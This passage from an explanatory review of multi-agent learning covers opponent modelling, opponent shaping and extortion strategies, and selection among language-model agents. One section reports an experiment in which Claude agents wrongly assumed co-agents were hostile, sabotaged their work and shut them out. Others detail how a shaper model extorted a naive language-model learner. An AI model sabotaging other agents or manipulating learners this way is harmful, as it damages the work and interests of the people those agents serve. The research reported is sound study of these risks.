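| Specialist trained against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Specialist trained against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |

The representation recovered most of what the ordinary network lost against attackers and lost almost nothing against defenders. He et al. also trained the expert design to predict the opponent's next action, but this did not improve its rewards. Reward alone seems to have been enough for the network to learn what it needed about this opponent.

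Albrecht and Stone call such methods implicit modelling. These methods can combine prediction and planning more naturally than a separate model. A separate model is easier to inspect, and an agent can use it with a different planning method.

### Reasoning about what the other agent believes

An agent using recursive reasoning predicts a co-player's action from what the co-player expects. Suppose a hider has chosen the left-hand box in seven of the last ten rounds. A seeker that counts will look in the left-hand box. A hider that models the seeker as a counter foresees this and hides in the right-hand box. A seeker that foresees this looks on the right, and so on. In practice, the agent stops at some fixed depth and assumes simple behaviour at the lowest level, such as counting or random choice.

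Each agent in this chain assumes that the other reasons one step less than it does. If the hider prefers the left-hand box and doesn't reason about the seeker, the sophisticated seeker that looks on the right will lose about 70% of rounds, while the counter would have won about 70%. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. An agent that considers three possible models of the other at every step has to work through 81 chains of reasoning at a depth of four. Albrecht and Stone cite a study in which people reasoned to an average depth of 1.5, and simulations in which going deeper than 2 brought no significant benefit.

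*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that predicts its opponent's behaviour at several depths of reasoning. The agent first fits a policy to the opponent's past actions. If the opponent is still learning, this policy is always somewhat out of date, so the agent simulates the game, finds the opponent's best responses to the agent's own policy, and trains a second predicted policy on them. It repeats this process to produce predictions at increasing depths, then uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they match the opponent's recent moves.

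This worked better than earlier methods, especially against opponents that were themselves learning or reasoning. However, the computation needed for an accurate simulation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, and errors in the simulated environment add up along the way. Yu and colleagues also proved a limit on the method's error, and that limit rises with each added depth. (An agent that can predict how an opponent learns can also try to influence it, which is the subject of the next section.)

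### Modelling compared with reacting to reward

Ordinary Q-learning, which reacts only to reward and doesn't model other agents, is enough as long as an agent's co-players never change their policies, but modelling them gives the agent an advantage when their policies do change.

In the coordination game described earlier, a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 needed 22 failures before it stopped playing A against a co-player that had switched to B. Another agent could use the same step size to update an estimate of how likely the co-player is to play A. Its estimate would fall from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and after seven rounds it would drop below one half and the agent would switch to B. This agent needs about a third as many rounds because it knows the payoffs. When it sees the co-player choose B, it can work out that A has become worse and B better, whereas the Q-learner learns only about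 the action it took.

In return, the agent has to know the payoffs, observe its co-players' actions and store more numbers. In the ten-agent game described earlier, a Q-learner keeps five estimates, while an agent that counts the actions of each of its nine co-players keeps 45, five for each. If the co-players coordinate, separate counts won't show this, and a record of their joint actions would need almost two million entries.

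An agent that plays a best response to a wrong model of its co-player may do worse than if it had ignored the model, and may become easy to exploit. Some methods therefore limit how much the agent relies on the model. For example, the agent can assume that its co-player's true action frequencies lie within some distance of the observed ones, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case within that range. A larger distance protects the agent more if the model is wrong, but reduces what it gains if the model is accurate.

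### Modelling an opponent in the fog

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), released in October 2026, measured the benefit of opponent modeling in a game where each agent sees only part of the map. Two agents race for pieces of food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each piece is worth one point. The dense map has five pieces near the centre, and the sparse map has seven scattered behind walls. An agent can see two cells in thick fog and five in thin fog, but not through walls. The maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players should each get half of the food.

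The baseline was a deep Q-network. The modelling agent had the same network plus a heat map showing where the opponent was probably heading. A transformer produced the heat map from up to 50 past observations. To train the transformer, the researchers labelled each moment of a finished game with the food that the opponent went on to reach. They had to do this training before the Q-network started learning, because otherwise the early heat maps were useless and the Q-network learned to ignore them and never recovered. Training the two agents took about seven hours in total per run on one graphics processor.

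Both agents trained against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food it knows about. The researchers then tested them against two other opponents. One commits to a randomly chosen piece of food. The other, a tracker, sees the whole map and races to food near the learner. The table shows how much more food the modelling agent collected than the baseline on the sparse map. For the last two columns, the researchers blanked out the heat map after training.

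| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog | Thick fog, blanked | Thin fog, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +0.64 | +0.41 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Random choice of food | +0.31 | +0.52 | −0.37 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Against the greedy opponent, the modelling agent collected between 95% and 99.9% of an equal share, compared with 77% to 88% for the baseline. It gained little against the tracker, because the tracker's destination depends on the learner's own actions and predicting it provides little new information. It also gained little on the dense map, where both agents collected about an equal share because an agent that lost a race for one piece of food always had another nearby.

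These results come from runs in which the network learned from three steps of reward at a time, which made training fairly reliable. With one step at a time, the baseline often failed to learn. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three of its runs ended with less than half of an equal share. The modelling agent never failed in this way, and much of its advantage remained after the researchers blanked out the heat map. Against the tracker in thin fog, for example, its lead fell only from 1.13 pieces to 0.87. The heat map evidently made training more stable, even where its predictions helped little during play.

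Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The lead of 0.12 over the baseline against the tracker, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.39. The heat map also summarises past observations that the baseline never received, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than from modelling the opponent. Petran and Edelkamp found some support for this simpler explanation when they gave both agents a running map of where the food and the opponent were likely to be. The average lead over the baseline against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04 in thin fog, but was still 0.60 in thick fog.

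### How well language models predict

Language-model agents do not always make good use of the record of play in their context. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave three open models a problem much like the Bayesian one above, in which the opponent was one of two types. They asked the models directly for the answer and also trained a probe, a simple statistical readout meant to recover the answer from a network's internal activity.

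When the prompt stated how often each type chose each action, the probe identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When the frequencies also depended on whether a round was labelled blue or red, accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

The models' estimates also became less responsive as a game went on. In the early rounds, Llama 3.1 70B changed its internal estimate by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but in later rounds it changed the estimate too little. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round ten. An agent like this would be slow to notice if a co-player changed its policy late in a game.

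A model with a good estimate could still choose badly. In a simpler task with a fixed opponent, Sobotka and colleagues used the probe to recover each model's estimate, then calculated the best response to it. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

An agent can also play better without predicting well. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a two-choice game of hide-and-seek. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected and how likely it was to choose each action. After they fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good choices, its average score as the seeker, against an opponent that reasons recursively, rose from −13.5 to +2.3 over 50 rounds. Yet a version fine-tuned in a similar way predicted the opponent's actions less accurately than a constant guess of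 50%. A player can choose well in this game with very inaccurate probabilities because forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to report what its opponent expected it to do. These reports, too, were less accurate than a constant guess. In a test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own report and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct one. The test was small, but the large gap suggests that GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about an opponent's beliefs than at inferring it.

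### When agents misread each other's intentions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents drew the wrong conclusion from accurate observations. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model spent four hours rewriting a program, each in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. They all worked on the same copy of the program, so progress by one set the others back. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

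Anthropic reports that all the models it tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, though it gives no exact rate. The agents began to sabotage each other's work, although each was only following its instructions. How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, though Mythos-class models often shut the other agents out before making peace. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent forced the others out or were still unresolved after four hours.

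Anthropic built the conflict into the task, so these rates describe what the models do once in such a conflict. They don't measure how common these conflicts are in ordinary use, although Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment.

In Bayesian terms, the agents had given too little or no prior probability to a colleague with incompatible instructions. An agent that finds its work overwritten learns little about whether it is facing a saboteur or such a colleague, because either would overwrite it. If each would do so 90% of the time, the observation doesn't change the odds between them. The agent's conclusion then depends on its starting assumptions, unless it looks for another kind of evidence.

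Retaliation makes the problem worse because it gives the other agents real evidence of hostility. Agents can supply the missing evidence by communicating. In many episodes that ended in a truce, the agents left each other written messages explaining that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

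## Influencing how other agents learn

If a co-player learns from an agent's behaviour, the agent's current actions affect what the co-player does later. The agent can therefore choose an action partly to influence what the co-player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the co-player is a partner.

An agent can sometimes earn more by influencing what its co-player learns than by always playing a best response to the co-player's current policy. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to match but prefer different options. Suppose an agent earns 2 points when both choose A and 1 when both choose B, its co-player's payoffs are the other way round, and they have settled on B. The agent's best response is to keep playing B for 1 point a round. But if the co-player is a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1, the agent can do better by playing A. Each mismatch shrinks the learner's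 estimate for B, which starts at 2, by a tenth. If the learner tries A once in this period, its estimate for A rises from 0 to 0.1, and after 29 mismatches the estimate for B falls below that. The learner then switches to A and stays there. The agent has given up about 29 points, but it earns an extra point in every later round.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a general learning rule, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the total discounted reward that each agent can expect. A naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. If agent 2 is naive, its step is

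Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is its step size. A naive agent 1 would likewise try to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after agent 2 has taken its next learning step. For a small step, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Agent 1 works out how this quantity changes with θ₁ and moves θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the same as the naive learner's. The extra term is the product of how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy shifts and how much agent 1 can redirect agent 2's learning by changing its own policy.

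Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects, so x = 1 is tit-for-tat and x = 0 is constant defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average rewards per round over a long game are V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy² and V₂ = 1 + 4xy − y − xy². When x and y are both one half, agent 1's naive term is −0.75, so a naive learner would reciprocate less. The extra term is η × 3 × 3, which is 1.8 if agent 2's step size η is 0.2. The total is then +1.05, so agent 1 reciprocates more. This makes cooperation more profitable for agent 2, and agent 2's cooperation is worth more to agent 1 than the points agent 1 gives up by reciprocating.

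Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. A naive learner earned more against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although it earned less than the LOLA agent that was shaping its learning.

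LOLA assumes that an agent knows its co-player's payoffs, learning rule and policy parameters, although it can estimate the parameters from the co-player's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with both true and estimated parameters in the Coin Game, where two players collect coloured coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. With the true parameters, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. With estimated parameters, the share was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from players who ignore colour.

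The formula also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. The original rule also leaves out the term for how changing θ₁ affects the amount agent 1 gains from a shift in θ₂. In the example above, this term is only −0.2 and does not change the direction of the step, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that keeping it is essential for stability.

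### Extortion

Tit-for-tat makes cooperation pay equally for both players. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that make it pay for both, but unequally. One of them takes a three-to-one share of everything above 1 point a round, the payoff from mutual defection. The extortioner remembers only the previous round:

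| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Extortioner's surplus over 1, minus three times the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The last column explains the odd fractions. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner in the first row goes from 1 in the previous round to an 11/13 chance of cooperating, a change of −4/26. The changes in the other rows are −13/26, 7/26 and 0, so each change is the last column divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes must average zero because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's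 surplus is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

Against a player who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points, and its victim averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. A victim who always defects averages about 1. When the victim raises its own surplus, it raises the extortioner's by three times as much, and its best response is to cooperate fully. The victim can't escape the extortion by remembering more rounds.

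A learner that considers only its own score will therefore come to accept the deal. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner demanding five to one. The learner kept making small changes to its policy that raised its score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 while the learner got 1.59. An extortioner that demands more can push its maximum score towards 4.33, but the victim's score then approaches 1, which leaves the victim no reason to cooperate.

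People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people, once they had had time to learn, cooperated about as often with extortionate computer programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long and the people knew they were playing a computer.

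Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If two players each hold their own surplus at three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. This fits the observation in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* that extortionate strategies are powerful individually but unstable in evolving populations. A victim can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. This gives an extortioner that can learn a reason to offer better terms, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. The victim gains nothing by refusing if the extortioner's policy is fixed.

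### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that extortion can also be a step towards cooperation. They trained agents to maximise their total reward over several episodes, during which the agents could watch a co-player learn. These agents learned to extort naive learners, but when two of the extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Two extortioners that never changed would earn only 1 point each. But the best response to extortion is to cooperate, so while both are learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

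The training group had to include naive learners, because groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. None of those agents could observe how its own behaviour affected a co-player's learning. Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's real policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, and the two agents learn to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the resemblance disappears, both agents try to extort each other, and both receive low rewards.

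Weis and colleagues did not use naive learners, because an agent that adapts to its co-player during a game, as their sequence models do, is already a fast learner that another agent can shape. In their 100-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 1 point each, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

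The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the other, predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict the sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the actions that score well, and the researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games. Across ten random seeds, both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other.

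This cooperation gave way to mutual defection under either of two changes. In the first, the researchers told the agents at the start of every game either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or that they were facing another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents met only learners. An agent that already knows its co-player, or always meets the same kind, has little reason to learn to infer a policy and adapt to it, and without that adaptation the other agent has nothing to shape. The second result is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because the researchers also changed its pretraining data from games between fixed strategies to random moves. However, the A2C agents, which had no such pretraining, also defected.

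Weis and colleagues then tested the causal chain one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to each one during the game.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted during each game. The extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and 1.25 with A2C.
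3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. During each game, each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more. The weight updates reinforced this, and cooperation increased from game to game.

With A2C, the last step was unstable, and some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection. In the full experiment, the games against fixed strategies kept giving the agents a reason to adapt, which may have helped prevent a relapse.

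### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could influence another's training. Both players were copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each chose its move by producing a single letter. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The naive player saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every game.

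The other player, the shaper, was trained with a method called ShapeLLM. It played five games before each update to its weights, and was trained to maximise its total reward over all five. Its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, including in earlier games, which gave it information about how the naive player was changing.

The researchers used five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but if both go straight, they each lose 5 points. In the stag hunt, players earn 4 points each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The last game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The table shows average points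 per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Shaping helped both players in the last two games. Without a shaper, 90% of the pairs in the stag hunt settled on hunting hare. In the game with the bonus, the naive learner still learned to cooperate, even though its own payoffs matched an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

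In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner did much worse than it would have against an extortioner. A lone defector earns 4 points in this version, and Press and Dyson's formula then limits an extortioner to 3.67, because the victim must earn at least 1 to have any reason to cooperate. The shaper earned 3.96, and the naive learner earned far less than the 1 point it could have earned by defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the naive learner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then the naive learner was probably defecting too rarely to discover that defecting earned more.

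Extra information alone did not produce this advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner running counts for the current game, it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to gain in the game of chicken, but the advantage reversed when they changed the other player's starting policy.

A newer system shows more directly that gradual change matters. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a small network, DUOS, to act as a learning rule. After each match, it uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the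 naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner, which can keep its strategy fixed and wait, DUOS had to keep changing its policy to get this result. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

### Beyond small matrix games

Most of these results come from games with two players and two moves, where a learner can easily connect a co-player's response to its own last action. In larger games, a reward may depend on many earlier actions, and the evidence for shaping is more mixed.

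Meulemans and colleagues had some success with CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from picking, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. The trained agents got naive co-players to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive co-players also earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods. However, the naive co-players could not start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly.

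DUOS did not learn to shape its co-players in the Coin Game. It finished third of five methods, and its learning rule became almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of the rule caused this failure, because in this game it could shrink or reverse an ordinary update but not enlarge it.

For large language models, computation is an obstacle too. LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, so for two models with 2 billion parameters each, the full table of second derivatives would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage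 Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · (discounted sum of A₁ at earlier steps)

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and agent 1's earlier advantages add up to −2, because the other agent has been treating it badly. An action that costs agent 1 half a point and the other agent 1.5 points then scores −0.5 + 0.9 × (−1.5) × (−2) = 2.2, so training reinforces the punishment. If the earlier advantages had added up to +2, the same action would have scored −3.2.

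Piche and colleagues trained several open language models on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, each player privately knows how much the coins are worth to it, and the players exchange written messages before proposing a split. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, was so cooperative that greedy agents could exploit it.

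These results are the best evidence that shaping can work when agents negotiate in words. Training requires every agent's rewards, though the finished model runs without them. A developer has those rewards when training all the agents together, but usually not when the agents belong to different companies. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as suitable for more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information.

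The near-total exploitation in the ShapeLLM experiments may be harder to reproduce outside the laboratory. The naive model learned from games against a single co-player, but a developer retraining a model on records of its interactions would normally include many co-players, each with only a small influence. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar point about batches: if a learner averages over 1,000 games before each update, one action in one game has about a thousandth of the effect.

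### When responsiveness becomes a weakness

Learning in context does not give an agent the same protection, because a transcript may contain only one co-player's behaviour. Weis and colleagues froze an agent's weights in their second step, but it still adapted within each game, which let another agent extort it. A language model deployed with frozen weights can therefore still be shaped by other agents if it adjusts to what it reads.

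A player that always defects is immune to extortion because its co-player cannot change its behaviour. But it gives up the benefits of cooperation, and even against the three-to-one extortioner it earns less than a player that gives in. An agent that wants these gains has to respond to its co-players, which allows them to manipulate it.

The agent can still set limits, for example by comparing its recent average with the 1 point a round that constant defection guarantees, and defecting whenever the average is lower. This rule would have stopped the exploitation in the ShapeLLM experiment, where the naive learner earned 0.10. It would not have stopped the three-to-one extortion, because its victim still earns 1.91. To recognise extortion, the agent would also need to know its co-player's earnings.

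Developers can also train an agent against opponents built to exploit it. Lee and colleagues did this with DUOS, adding each new exploiter to the agent's training opponents. In matching pennies, this reduced the agent's exploitability, a measure of how much an opponent can win from it, from 0.376 to 0.144.

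## Acceptance and refusal as selection pressure

Co-players can shape an agent's behaviour even if it ignores everything they do, as long as they decide whether it stays in use. When a shop drops one pricing program and buys another, it changes which programs are in the market, even though neither program learns anything from the switch. Buyers, voters and users do the same whenever they accept some offers and refuse others, even without explaining their choices. This process is selection, and it requires agents that behave differently from one another, a way of passing behaviour on to later agents, and a link between how an agent behaves and how often others keep or copy it.

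### The replicator rule

The standard model of selection is the replicator rule. Let x be the share of agents that show some behaviour, f the success of that behaviour (for example, sales per round) and f̄ the average success of the whole population. The share in the next round is

x′ = x · f / f̄

A behaviour that does twice as well as the average doubles its share, and one that matches the average keeps its share.

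Suppose 10% of sellers exaggerate, and they make 1.1 sales a round while honest sellers make 1. Average sales per seller are 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01, so after one round the exaggerators' share is 0.1 × 1.1/1.01, or 10.9%. Each round multiplies the ratio of exaggerating to honest sellers by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, and after 20 rounds it is 1.1²⁰/9 = 0.75, a share of about 43%. After 50 rounds the share is 93%. No seller has changed its pitch, and the buyers may not have noticed any difference between the two kinds.

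A behaviour's success often depends on how common it is. Suppose buyers become warier as exaggeration spreads, so that each exaggerator makes 0.02 fewer sales a round for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of sellers who exaggerate. Exaggerators and other sellers then do equally well when that share reaches 60%, and it stops rising.

The rule leaves out chance, which can spread a behaviour through a small population. It also doesn't explain where new behaviours come from. If copying errors tend in one direction, a population can shift that way without selection. Biologists call this mutation bias, and it is easy to mistake for selection.

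### A market whose sellers know nothing

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. For 25 rounds, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions that each required two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, there was no penalty for mistakes, but every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost 1.

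When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents as a parent. A language model then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent. The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, and had no memory of earlier rounds. In a neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly picked agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

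| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent lost over 200 units a round in either market, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round.

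Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though prices did not depend on it. The agents that wrote more ran out of money, and they also tended to get more answers right (correlation 0.82). Buyers who select for one trait can therefore change another that they never considered.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, which suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but this bias may explain some of the rise to 94% in the first market. It cannot explain the fall to 10%, which went in the opposite direction. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

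### The donor game

Selection can also favour helping others, if agents help those who have been helpful. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether this happens among language models playing the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. A donor gains from giving only if later donors see the gift and reward it, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. Each donor is therefore shown what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds back.

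At the end of the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies, then the game restarted. This continued for ten generations. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

Over five runs per model, the average rose across generations for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away changed by +4.35%, +1.23% and −1.65% per generation respectively. (When donors could also pay to punish a recipient, Claude's groups became richer and Gemini's poorer.)

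Two of the five Claude runs failed to become cooperative. Their first generations gave away 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents often planned to give more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents planned to give less. The experiment had no neutral condition to measure this mutation bias. There was also some sign of selection, which favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run.

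*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises a different objection, that the game has a fixed end, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Giving in the last round brings no later reward, so an agent that knows which round is last gives nothing. This removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. The agents in the donor game didn't know how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't reason this way. But selection doesn't depend on reasoning, and over enough generations it could still favour strategies that happened to give less in later rounds.

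### Newer models in other games

Later experiments with newer models have used other games, and one of them reverses part of the ranking. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each, and then code them. Populations of 12 agents evolved by a Moran process, in which a copy of one agent replaces another at each step until all 12 are of the same kind. More successful agents are more likely to be copied. If the three kinds were equally successful and started in equal numbers, each would take over the population in a third of runs.

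The cooperative kind took over more often than either of the others in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Its highest rate was 70%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and a prompt that asked the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies. OpenAI's older model had been the least cooperative of the three in the donor game. Results for a company's older model are therefore weak evidence about its newer ones, though the change of game may also explain some of the difference.

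These figures measure how a model's aggressive strategies fare against its cooperative ones. They don't measure how cooperative the model is when left to itself, because the prompt told it which kind of strategy to write. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other all the time and with aggressive ones only 2.6% of the time. The aggressive strategies died out because the other agents refused to cooperate with them, which left them averaging 1.06 points a round, compared with 2.32 for the cooperative ones.

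Cooperation did much worse when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake. Under these conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's populations ended up entirely aggressive in up to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have produced 67%, so selection added at most ten percentage points.

Refusal also works less well in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant that runs on one of three models. Each user tells their assistant to pursue either its own interest or the group's. The assistants play games such as the public goods game, in which each contributor gives up 1 point, and the game doubles the total and shares it equally among all group members. Each contribution returns half a point to its contributor in a group of four and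 about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see only how many others contributed in the last round, so they can't withhold help from a free rider without withholding it from everyone.

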